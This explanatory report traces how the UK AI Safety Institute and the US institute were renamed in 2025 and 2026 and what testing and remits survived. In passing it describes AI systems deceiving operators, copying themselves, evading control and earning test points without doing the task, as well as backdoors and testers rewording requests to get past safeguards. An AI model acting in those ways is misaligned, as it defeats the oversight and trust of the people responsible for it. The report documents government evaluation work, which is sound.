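# What Survived of Government AI Safety Work After the UK and US Institutes Were Renamed in 2025

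## What were the UK and US AI safety institutes, and when were they renamed?

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government research body that tests advanced artificial intelligence for dangerous abilities and funds outside research on making it safer. Its American counterpart is a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency responsible for measurement and technical standards. Both date from November 2023 and were originally called the AI Safety Institute. The British government changed "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025. In June 2025 the Trump administration also dropped "Safety", renaming the US body the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The US body became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026.

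The two renamings of 2025 are weak evidence about what the UK institute and the US centre went on doing, because a ministry can rename a laboratory without changing its experiments, or cut its staff without changing its name. Many people who worry about AI risk took the renamings as evidence that governments were abandoning work on the most serious dangers. Whether they were right depends on the work the two bodies did afterwards.

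### Why governments wanted their own testers

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a much stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. GPT-4 was then a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It no longer counts as one. Developers train such a model on vast amounts of text and other data rather than programming each ability, and then find out what it can do, sometimes months after release. The same model may write software, tutor a chemistry student and draft emails for a fraudster.

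In 2023 the people testing new AI models were mostly employees of the companies that stood to profit from releasing them, and few civil servants had the skills or the computers to check their conclusions. Alarm about AI was also rising. That May, hundreds of professors and the heads of major AI companies signed a statement by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, in which they ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

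Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, responded with a taskforce and an international summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. He announced the AI Safety Institute, the first state body of its kind, a week before the summit and launched it there. The Biden administration announced a US institute during the summit, days after Joe Biden signed a wide-ranging order on AI, "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence" (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14110*, 2023). Other governments copied the idea, and at a second summit in Seoul in May 2024 leaders agreed to link the institutes in a network whose members included Japan, Singapore, Canada and the European Union.

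### How an evaluation works

The institutes' main tool is the model evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are measures a developer adds so that a model refuses or blocks harmful requests.

To test whether a model can break into computers, testers set up a target with known weaknesses on an isolated network, give the model the tools a human hacker would have, and let it try many times. They can then compare its success rate with that of human experts or older models, and repeat the tests on new models to find a trend. The AI Security Institute has used its cyber tests to compare open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, with closed models, which stay on the developer's servers. Two recent Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models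 from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months.

To test behaviour, testers put the model in an invented situation, such as one where it could finish a job faster by breaking a rule, and watch what it does. To test safeguards, they act as attackers, rewording a forbidden request or putting it in a story until the model complies, and record how much effort that took.

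A low score doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability, because a better prompt or better tools might have let it complete the task. A high score can also mislead, because a model may find a way to earn the points without doing the task. The US centre's research blog has an article on this kind of cheating.

A pre-deployment evaluation takes place before the developer releases the model to the public, while the developer can still act on the findings. At that stage the model exists only on the developer's machines, so a government tester needs the company's permission, usually given under a voluntary agreement that does not legally bind the developer. The UK institute's testers reportedly found several serious weaknesses in one model that could have helped someone develop biological weapons, and the developer fixed them before launch.

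After a model is released, the testers can examine it without anyone's permission, by buying access like any customer or, if it is open-weight, by downloading it. They can also examine foreign models whose makers would never have given them early access. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and the US centre then published an assessment, which NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page still lists among its news. Officials learn from such tests what is already in circulation. The developer of a closed model can still tighten its safeguards or withdraw it, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copies. A government that kept testing but lost its early access would therefore have lost a lot, even if it completed as many evaluations as before.

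### Misuse, loss of control and social harms

People often use "AI risk" to mean different things, and much of the disagreement over the institutes' names comes from treating those meanings as the same.

Misuse occurs when a person uses a model to pursue a harmful aim. Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary who renamed the UK institute, listed examples in the UK science department's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025): chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. An evaluator studying misuse asks how much more a bad actor would achieve with the model than without it.

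Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, and it can happen without a bad actor. In *Trump's Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'* (Talking Points Memo, 2026), Jason Blazakis describes the fear that a system far more intelligent than its makers might develop goals that differ from theirs, or pursue the goals they gave it in ways they never foresaw, and that they might discover this too late to do anything about it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known proponents of this view, argue that the outcome could be human extinction. Blazakis contrasts them with technology investors such as Marc Andreessen, who expect ever more capable AI to bring abundance. The main technical response to this danger is alignment research, which tries to make an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, even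 when it is more capable than they are.

Social harms include bias, such as a recruitment tool that marks down women's applications, and concerns about free speech or privacy. They build up across many ordinary uses of AI, mostly by people who intend nothing wrong, and they need different tests from the ones weapons experts design. Kyle said the renamed institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

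The categories overlap. The skills that would help a criminal break into a hospital's computers would also help a model escape its developer's control, so one cyber evaluation can bear on both misuse and loss of control. But an evaluator who tests a model only by posing as a criminal may miss misbehavior toward an honest user. The word "safety" covers all of these concerns, while "security" suggests enemies and criminals, so a reader could reasonably wonder whether it still included loss of control.

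### The names in order

| Name | In use | Home in government |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation Model Taskforce, later Frontier AI Taskforce (UK) | April to November 2023 | Science department |
| AI Safety Institute (UK) | 2 November 2023 to 14 February 2025 | Science department |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | Since 14 February 2025 | Science department until July 2026, then the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet |
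| US AI Safety Institute | November 2023 to 3 June 2025 | NIST, in the Commerce Department |
| CAISI (US) | 3 June 2025 to autumn 2026 | NIST, in the Commerce Department |
| CAISSI (US) | Since autumn 2026 | NIST, in the Commerce Department |

The British organisation was fairly continuous from the taskforce to the renamed institute. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, chaired the taskforce in 2023 and was still chairing the institute when it changed its name in 2025. Kyle announced the change on 14 February at the Munich Security Conference, a yearly meeting of defence and foreign-policy officials, days after an international AI summit in Paris. Administratively, only the name changed. GOV.UK's organisation record for the *AI Safety Institute* (2025) lists the old body as closed that day, with the status "changed_name" and the AI Security Institute as its successor. Kyle said that the institute's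 work "won't change", though the same announcement included a new team on criminal misuse.

Some seventeen months later, in July 2026, Andy Burnham became prime minister. He abolished the science department and moved the institute into a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) lists the new office among the reforms. The institute's website still describes it as a directorate of the old department. By September, ministers were announcing the institute's appointments through the centre of government, as in the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

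The US presidency changed hands between the American institute's founding and its first renaming. Donald Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, but the institute continued to operate. On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that he was turning it into a centre that the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) called "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science".

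### The "super intelligence" order of September 2026

The US centre's present name comes from a much broader executive order, a directive to the executive branch that needs no vote in Congress. Trump signed the order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), on 29 September 2026. *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"* (Mills, 2026) gives its number as 14434. The order requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" wherever they used to write "artificial intelligence" or "AI".

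Trump had tried out the phrase at the United Nations the week before, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). He then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super" and "superior" intelligence, and about 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes went to "super". The requirement covers letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents, but exempts existing rules, contracts and grants. An executive order cannot rewrite a statute, so Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a definition for Congress and advise whether it should replace the one in law.

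NIST's general page on artificial intelligence, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), was last modified on 30 September, the day after the order was signed. The US centre's change of name is harder to date. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, already uses the name CAISSI and describes CAISI as in use "until recently", which leaves a window of less than six weeks after the order. The order is almost certainly the cause, since it applies to agency websites and public communications and the new name contains the required phrase. But simply substituting that phrase would have produced "Center for SI Standards and Innovation", so somebody in the government also rearranged the rest of the name.

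Trump's order uses "superintelligence" for whatever federal law already defines as artificial intelligence, Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that humans set, including a spam filter. Researchers normally keep the word for a system that outthinks the best human minds in nearly every field. When NIST writes that the US centre evaluates "SI systems", it means AI systems, and the centre has not taken on a new mission to study superintelligence in the researchers' sense. Officials have also applied the new term unevenly. Giella found "AI" four times on a State Department page about the department's "flagship effort on Super Intelligence", and in six of the twelve research projects on an Energy Department list.

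### Neither body is a regulator

A regulator can set binding rules and punish those who break them. The Associated Press story draws a comparison with cars, where the US road-safety agency crashes vehicles into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards that manufacturers have to meet. The AI bodies do something like the crash tests but cannot set binding standards.

The British government set up its institute to carry out research and inform ministers, and gave it no authority to license models or fine developers. NIST describes the US centre's dealings with industry in terms of voluntary agreements and standards. In both countries a company can decline to hand over an unreleased model, and a worrying test result does not by itself delay a launch. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the British institute as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation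 grow louder. Both bodies already lacked legal force in 2023, when they still had "Safety" in their names, so the renamings did not remove it.

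## What did the new official remits keep, drop and add?

The UK institute's official remit in 2025 kept almost everything except testing for bias. The US centre's remit changed more. Lutnick kept the testing and the voluntary agreements, but he narrowed the list of risks and gave the centre the new job of defending American companies and standards abroad. The centre got no new tasks when it was renamed again in autumn 2026.

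### The UK institute in 2023 and 2025

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), is the fullest statement of the original British remit. The department gave the institute three functions: to evaluate advanced AI systems, do basic research on making them safer, and pass information between companies, governments and the public.

Evaluators were to test for four things, namely abilities useful to criminals and weapon-makers, effects on society such as bias and manipulation, weak safeguards, and signs that people might lose control of a system. Loss of control covered a model's ability to deceive its operators, to copy itself without help and possibly to build more powerful AI. The Sunak government's launch announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, was equally broad, listing risks from "social harms like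 bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely, which ministers thought very unlikely.

Kyle described the renamed institute's remit three times in February 2025. His department issued a press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, on the day of the Munich announcement. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, the MP who chairs the House of Commons science committee. *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), a written statement to Parliament of the same date, covered much of the same material.

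| Subject | Founding paper, November 2023 | Press release, 14 February 2025 | Letter and statement, 24 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Testing priority | In focus | In focus |
| Cyber-attacks | Testing priority | In focus | In focus |
| Fraud | Absent | In focus | In focus |
| Child sexual abuse | Absent | In focus, with a new team | In focus |
| Bias | Testing priority | Not a focus | Not a focus, left to other programmes |
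| Freedom of speech | Absent | Not a focus | Not a focus |
| Loss of human control | Testing priority | Absent | A risk Britain "cannot afford to ignore" |

The new remit added fraud and child sexual abuse, neither of which was named in the 2023 priorities, although those did include "cyber-criminality". Kyle created a criminal misuse team to study crime and security problems jointly with the Home Office, the British interior ministry. One of its first subjects was the use of AI to make sexual images of children. The team would look for ways to keep abusers from using the technology, while the government prepared a law against owning AI tools optimised for making such images.

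The partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research organisation, was probably less new than the press release's future tense suggested. Kyle told Onwurah that the institute would "continue to work closely" with partners across government, and he described its work with the laboratory in the present tense. The two were assessing what advanced AI can do in "dual-use" science, which serves both peaceful research and weapons. DSIT had also planned in 2023 for the institute to draw on defence and national-security experts.

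The press release doesn't mention loss of control, and anyone who read nothing else would have concluded that the institute now dealt only with human wrongdoers. Ten days later, Kyle cited the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the science led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. In the written statement he added that the institute would be "critical to this mission". Loss of control, the danger that worries the pessimists most, therefore stayed in the British remit. But each document covered it in only one paragraph near the end, as a future risk, and Kyle assigned no team or test to it, whereas criminal misuse got a team on the first day.

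Kyle also made two smaller changes to the institute's remit. He instructed it to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". Open models had been in scope since 2023, so only the interest in a model's country of origin was new. He also spoke of sharing the institute's work with Britain's allies, whereas DSIT had promised in 2023 to make it available to the world. The difference may be small in practice, since by early 2024 the institute already planned to publish only some of its results.

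### The end of bias testing

Kyle told Parliament that the new name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". His claim is fair for weapons and cyber-attacks, which the institute had chosen as its two main lines of misuse research by February 2024. But it is wrong about bias, because the institute had tested for it and published the results.

The AI Safety Institute (2024) had a language model act as a friend giving careers advice to invented teenagers with various hobbies, school subjects and personalities. The researchers varied the teenager's sex or the parents' occupations. When a teenager who liked French and History had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93 per cent of the time. When the parents were less affluent, it recommended diplomat 13 per cent of the time and historian 74 per cent. The researchers chose careers because they wanted to study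 a bias that could measurably harm the user, in this case through lower earnings. They also repeated an outside study of image generators on newer models, and found that the pictures had improved but the stereotypes persisted.

After these tests, the institute planned more work on social effects, particularly those on users' psychology and beliefs. Bias may therefore have been losing priority a year before Kyle removed it from the remit.

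Kyle named two other government efforts that cover the subject. The Fairness Innovation Challenge supports the development of remedies for bias and discrimination, and the department's work on "AI assurance" is meant to ensure that the economy adopts AI responsibly. He did not say that either would test frontier models. As far as these documents show, the government stopped that testing rather than moving it.

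Freedom of speech is different because DSIT did not list it among the institute's priorities in 2023. The nearest subjects were disinformation and effects on democracy, and some politicians regard work on these as a cover for policing speech. Kyle reassured those politicians by ruling out work on freedom of speech, and the research programme lost little.

The word "security" also changed meaning. In 2023 DSIT defined "AI security" narrowly, as protecting AI systems from attackers who might disrupt or steal from them. It defined "AI safety" as understanding, preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental. By those definitions, a terrorist or fraudster who gets help from a chatbot is a safety problem, and so is a model that gets out of control. Nearly everything on Kyle's list for the Security Institute is something his department had called safety fifteen months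 earlier.

### The US centre's new tasks

The original American mission was vaguer than the British one. NIST (2024) described an institute that would "advance the science of AI safety" and address the risks of advanced AI by developing tests and guidelines to "accelerate safe AI innovation". Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, published a strategy for the institute that May. The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* gives the strategy's two principles, that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. The institute would test advanced models, write guidelines for evaluating them and reducing their risks, and do technical research. Raimondo also wanted it to work with civil society and help launch the international network of safety institutes.

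Lutnick's statement of 3 June 2025, a U.S. Department of Commerce press release, replaced this with six tasks. Much of the practical work stayed. As before, the centre would sit inside NIST, sign voluntary agreements with developers, test their models' capabilities, and help industry write voluntary standards. The old institute already had agreements with model developers and, according to NIST, had run a joint pre-deployment evaluation with its British counterpart.

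The remit for testing became narrower. Raimondo had spoken of "potential and emerging risks" without naming any, while Lutnick told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The list is open-ended, but "demonstrable" favours dangers that testers can already show in a laboratory over those that researchers expect from future systems. Loss of control may or may not qualify, depending on who judges the demonstrations.

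Lutnick's additions mostly concern foreign countries:

- The centre assesses the abilities of "adversary" AI systems, how widely people are adopting foreign ones, and who is ahead in the international competition.
- It looks for security flaws and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, including backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a secret trigger can set off.
- It represents American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and works for US "dominance" of international AI standards.

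The search for backdoors is closer to the pessimists' concerns than it may seem. A model that hides malicious behaviour from its users is a problem no matter who put the behaviour there, and methods for finding it in a Chinese model should also help find it in an American one. But in his text, Lutnick assigns the search only for adversaries' systems.

The biggest change from 2024 is the task of resisting foreign regulation. Raimondo had wanted the United States and its partners to ensure that societies upholding "human rights, safety, and trust" wrote the rules for AI. Under Lutnick, the same unit would argue abroad against rules that Washington considers excessive.

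The new remit mostly dropped the language of safety and the people outside industry. The word "safety" occurs in none of the six tasks. The remit no longer includes civil society or the international network, and the centre became "industry's primary point of contact" in the government. Alignment and loss of control are also absent, but Raimondo's announcement didn't name them either, so this is poor evidence of a change. "Innovation" was already part of the mission in 2024, preceded by the word "safe".

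Lutnick's remarks were harsher than the list of tasks he gave the centre. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that these standards would no longer limit innovators, but his list includes testing AI for threats to national security.

### NIST's agreement with outside researchers

NIST had begun to change its vocabulary before Lutnick changed the institute's name. It ran a consortium of more than 280 companies, universities and other organisations that worked with the institute on measuring AI under a standard research agreement. According to Smith (2025), in *AI Bias Is Not Ideological. It's Science*, *Wired* reported in March 2025 that NIST had rewritten this agreement. NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members and told them to prioritise "reducing ideological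 bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". The earlier agreement had encouraged researchers to look for bias and discrimination in models' output.

The change to the agreement with outside partners is the most direct deletion of safety language in the American documents, and it came almost three months before the US institute was renamed. Its reach was limited because the agreement doesn't govern the government's own testers. Bias remained a subject, but its meaning changed from unequal treatment of people to political slant, in line with an order Trump had signed in January.

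The consortium kept the name AI Safety Institute Consortium for about a year after the institute was renamed. In May 2026, NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium, gave it a broader aim of promoting innovation and the adoption of American AI, and required existing members to sign an amendment. One of its six task groups has "Bias Effects" in its title, but the problems NIST lists for that group are misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack, not discrimination against job applicants or tenants. The group's goal is to make language models dependable enough for intelligence analysts.

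### "SI" for "AI"

The US centre's present mission, on its NIST page, is Lutnick's list with a few words changed. It has the same opening sentence and the same six tasks in the same order. Apart from the centre's name, there are eleven substitutions, nine of which replace "AI" with "SI". The task of coordinating with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies contains neither abbreviation and is unchanged from the 2025 version.

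The remaining two substitutions concern NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which handles much of the agency's work on computing standards. Lutnick named it as the centre's partner on both voluntary and international standards, but the present page has "NIST staff" in both places. This change, which might suggest a small transfer of influence, predates the new name. Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)* preserves a copy of the NIST page from 20 March 2026, six months before Trump's order, and "NIST staff" is already there.

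In the mission text, the second renaming changed only the labels. Because "SI" has the same legal meaning as "AI", the scope of every task stayed the same.

### How much a remit proves

A minister who publishes a remit is instructing staff and addressing an outside audience. Kyle announced his at a conference of defence officials, and Lutnick was speaking to an industry that his president had promised to free from regulation. An explicit exclusion, such as Kyle's on bias, still deserves much more weight than a topic's omission, because an official who ignored the exclusion would be defying a minister in public.

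The British press release doesn't mention loss of control, but the AI Security Institute lists alignment, control and autonomy among its current research areas. Under autonomy, it asks whether AI systems can do their own AI research, copy themselves, manipulate people and evade attempts to control them, which is close to DSIT's 2023 wording. The institute also lists "human influence" and "societal resilience", so part of the old programme on social effects seems to have survived the ban on work on bias. These descriptions come from the institute's own website, and its tests and grants are better evidence of its work.

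A task can also stay in an official remit after work on it stops. Lutnick named biosecurity and chemical weapons as central concerns in June 2025. Eleven months later, NIST announced that it was "restarting" the consortium's group on chemical and biological security, so the group had lapsed at some point. The centre may have kept running its own tests in the meantime, but its mission text doesn't show whether it did.

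The 2025 texts don't show how much work either government was prepared to fund, and a government could keep a remit intact while halving the staff. Neither Kyle's three documents nor Lutnick's statement contains a budget or a staff number for the renamed bodies. DSIT's founding paper, by contrast, included a conditional promise to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year until the end of the decade. The UK institute now reports funding of £66 million a year.

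The US centre's mission page omits some of its instructions. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the centre further work with American developers, but the six tasks were not rewritten to include it. The list's general wording also allows work that it does not specifically mention. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), published on 24 November, the centre asked for comments on draft guidance about measuring uplift, the extra help a model gives someone attempting a task. NIST has also announced the centre's guidance on preparing for and responding to incidents that occur while developers are still training and evaluating a model. Lutnick's list does not mention such incidents, but it includes a general instruction to write guidelines that improve security.

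## Why did some observers read the new names as a retreat?

The pessimists argued that when a government removes the word "safety" from the name of its AI institute, the new name shows that it prioritises speed over caution. They concluded that such a government will not hold back its own AI companies, however dangerous their models become.

Few people wrote down the whole argument. *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) came closest. Paulo Carvão, a former IBM executive, is at the Harvard Kennedy School, and his co-authors were Harvard students. They wrote that "language is never neutral" and that the American renaming marked a pivot from reducing long-term risk to innovation, speed and global competition. As evidence they quoted Lutnick's complaint about censorship and regulation. They also cited OpenAI's March 2025 proposal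 to the White House to make the US institute a single "front door" to the federal government, so that companies would deal with it instead of a patchwork of state laws. They summed up that idea as "speed over scrutiny".

The last step, from speed to a lack of restraint, depends on a theory about races. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, describes the "Regulation Sacrifice", his name for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race because each month gained adds more to its security than oversight could by reducing risk. He thinks the belief is false, partly because a lead in AI doesn't last. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. But he also thinks that officials in many countries hold this belief, and those who do will see each new safety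 rule as helping a rival. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a race leaves developers less time to solve alignment, draws money away from safety research, encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety.

Any of these steps can be wrong even if the others are right. A minister might choose a name to please an ally. A government that wants businesses to adopt AI quickly may still want to know whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent. A government that dislikes regulation may change its mind after a bad accident. The argument persuaded people mainly because of what else was happening in 2025.

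### January to June 2025

In January, days after revoking Biden's AI order, Trump issued a directive on "removing barriers to American leadership in AI", as *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) recounts. The US institute was also losing its leaders. Laurie Locascio, the director of NIST, had left at the start of the year, and Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in early February. Kelly had overseen the agreements that let the institute test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that her departure left the institute's direction under Trump uncertain.

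The next week, governments met in Paris for the third summit in the series that began at Bletchley Park. The French hosts called it the AI Action Summit. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the audience that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, and that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". The summit's declaration had also lost much of its safety content during drafting. MLex, a news service that covers regulation, saw an early draft in which governments committed to monitoring companies' progress on their earlier voluntary promises. In the final text, governments merely "note" those promises, and a passage on the network of safety institutes is gone.

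About 60 countries signed the declaration, but the United States and Britain refused. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* treats the British refusal as the first sign that the government had changed its strategy. The refusal is weak evidence of that, because a government might refuse to sign a weak declaration whether it wants a stronger one or none at all. The British government said that the declaration lacked practical clarity and did not deal with "harder questions" about national security, according to The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Wildeford, in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, argued for taking safety more seriously and was also glad that neither country had signed.

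Kyle renamed the UK institute three days after Vance's speech, and observers immediately connected the two. Axios (2025), which reported the British plan a day early, mentioned it alongside Vance's remarks and quoted Kyle calling AI a technology "we need to supercharge, not suppress".

The most alarming American news came on 19 February, when Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* (2025) reported that NIST was about to dismiss 497 people and described the US institute as "gutted". The planned cuts covered employees still on probation, usually their first year, and most of the institute's staff were that new. In *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*, Meyer (2025) wrote that the institute now seemed "effectively done for".

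The prediction that the government would empty the institute in spring 2025 proved wrong. On 3 March NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees, about a seventh of the number that people had feared. Axios (2025) reported that 42 of them worked in the offices that handle subsidies for chip factories, and that none were technical staff. People still worried about the agency's capacity in May, when the administration was proposing cuts to NIST's budget and senior people were still leaving.

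In late May the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have stopped American states from regulating AI for ten years, though the Senate later removed that provision. On 27 May, Lutnick said at an awards ceremony that companies wanted somewhere to take a model and ask, "Is this a safe model?" ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes him as going on to say, "we're not going to regulate it".

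Two days later, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that the administration had chosen a name that kept "Safety", and that a draft press release gave the institute largely the same duties as before. By 3 June the administration had dropped the word. The pessimists could fairly see this late change as stronger evidence of a retreat than the renaming itself, since the administration apparently had an acceptable name that included "Safety" and then picked another.

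### What the critics objected to

Critics of the new names had different fears, and only some thought governments were giving up on catastrophic risks.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, objected to the UK institute's turn towards defence. Companies were starting to offer their models to armed forces and intelligence agencies. Khlaaf argued that these models have security holes, and that an adversary could extract sensitive data from a model trained on it. She welcomed the possibility that the institute would investigate these risks, but feared it would do so superficially and give military systems a "clean chit before they are ready". She wanted independent evaluation, insulated from industry partnerships. When Kyle announced the new name, he also announced a partnership with Anthropic to explore uses of its models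 in public services.

Other British critics were worried about bias. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, told The Independent that he was "deeply concerned" and that it was unclear whether any plan remained to deal with the harms the institute was dropping. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adds the constitutional point that a ministerial decision created the institute without legislation, and that its mandate shifted twice in 15 months. When the institute dropped the concerns of civil society groups, people affected by AI lost a way to contest the government's choices. These are serious complaints, but they concern social harms, and all of them could be true even if the government were doing more work than ever on loss of control.

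Carvão's objection was broader and grew over time. The day after Lutnick's announcement, Carvão (2025) wrote that it confirmed the administration's commitment to AI standards but moved the emphasis from safety to "secure innovation". By July, after analysing the 10,068 public comments submitted for Trump's AI Action Plan, he and his co-authors were warning about "accelerating past accountability". About 41 per cent of the submissions from large technology companies supported faster development with fewer constraints, while nearly 94 per cent of those from civil society focused on safety, responsible AI and the public interest. They concluded that the administration was ignoring civil society. The figures show which groups the new language pleased, but not whether the US centre's testers had changed what they did.

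The writers most worried about catastrophe wrote more about the race to build AI than about the institutes' new names. In *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, concluded from the Paris meeting that hopes of international coordination were collapsing and that some racing towards human-level AI now looked inevitable. He agreed that Britain and the United States were right not to sign the declaration, which he considered worse than nothing, but he blamed the American delegation for getting mentions of the dangers removed from it. He also acknowledged that governments might reverse course, perhaps in a hurry and after a crisis.

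In a 2025 *Taipei Times* column, Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute to campaign on such risks, called the Paris pledges "a step backwards for international and technical collaboration." He wanted the summit to address the concerns in the *International AI Safety Report*, which it mostly ignored.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit known for its very pessimistic view of AI, published *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* in May 2025. The paper describes a "Light-Touch" world, similar to the present one, in which private companies race and governments interfere little. It calls this world "extremely unsafe" and argues that racing makes developers less able to be cautious or to notice signs of danger. It recommends that governments build the legal and technical means to halt frontier development everywhere if they decide to. By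 that standard, a small institute testing models with the companies' permission was inadequate even when it was called a safety institute, so people who hold this view had little reason to become more pessimistic when the name changed.

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, treat the renamings as part of a longer trend. They list them as "institutional signals" along with the titles of the summits, which went from "Safety" at Bletchley to "Action" in Paris and "Impact" in Delhi. They accept that each change had its own cause, but argue that in all of them governments stopped publicly framing AI mainly around testing for catastrophic risks before release. Yet they report that the UK institute and several private testers expanded their access to unreleased models over the same period, so the trend they describe is partly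 a change in how governments talk.

### The case for continuity

Several observers disagreed with the pessimists at the time, including some who shared their fears. On the day of the British announcement, the AI policy newsletter Transformer published *The AI Security era has begun*, which noted that some people saw the change as a move away from catastrophic and existential risks, but answered, "I think it's the opposite."

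The newsletter Transformer argued that narrowing and renaming the work could protect it politically. In 2023 campaigners had pressed governments to include bias and ethics in AI safety. Many Republicans disliked that part of the package and were prepared to block all of it. A government that wanted to keep studying weapons and loss of control could therefore drop bias, call the rest "security" and give its opponents less to attack. Transformer thought the immediate motive was mostly to "suck up to Trump". It also quoted Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, who said that bad actors were not the only threat and that the institute still took seriously the problem of keeping control of "AGI-like systems", meaning AI with roughly human-level general ability.

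Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that lobbies for AI safeguards, also cared more about the work than the name. *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit* (MacKenzie) quotes ARI's president, Brad Carson: "The title above the door may change, but the work needs to go on." When Lutnick renamed the US body, Carson welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and asked lawmakers to make sure that the centre had enough resources and authority, in a statement that appears in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (MacKenzie). ARI's welcome was therefore conditional, and Carson had reason to sound friendly towards an administration he hoped to influence.

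The Center for Data Innovation, a think-tank project, reached a similar conclusion even though it wanted Britain to promote AI adoption. Ayesha Bhatti, its head of digital policy, complained in ITIF's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025) that the rebranding "achieves little" because the institute had always concentrated on extreme risks such as biological weapons and cyber threats. She considered that focus too narrow, so she had no motive to exaggerate how much of it survived. Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, was pleased that the Paris summit had turned away from talk of AI safety but still wanted governments to keep their testing institutions "under whatever name".

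Some independent evidence supports the idea that someone who favoured the institutes might rename them. In late 2024, before Trump took office, the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte introduced a bill to rename the US body the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. Obernolte considers biological weapons and hacking by AI serious enough to guard against. Days before the British renaming, Kyle also told *The Times* that he would pass a law requiring the leading laboratories to submit their models for testing before release. A minister planning to abandon the work would have been unlikely to promise to make it compulsory, though such a promise is easy to make.

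One weakness of the protection argument is that officials who change a name to placate people hostile to the work may later change the work for the same reason. In June 2025 Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* predicted that the renamed US centre would do "much of the same work", but cited the journalist Garrison Lovely's observation that loss of control was missing from the centre's list of risks.

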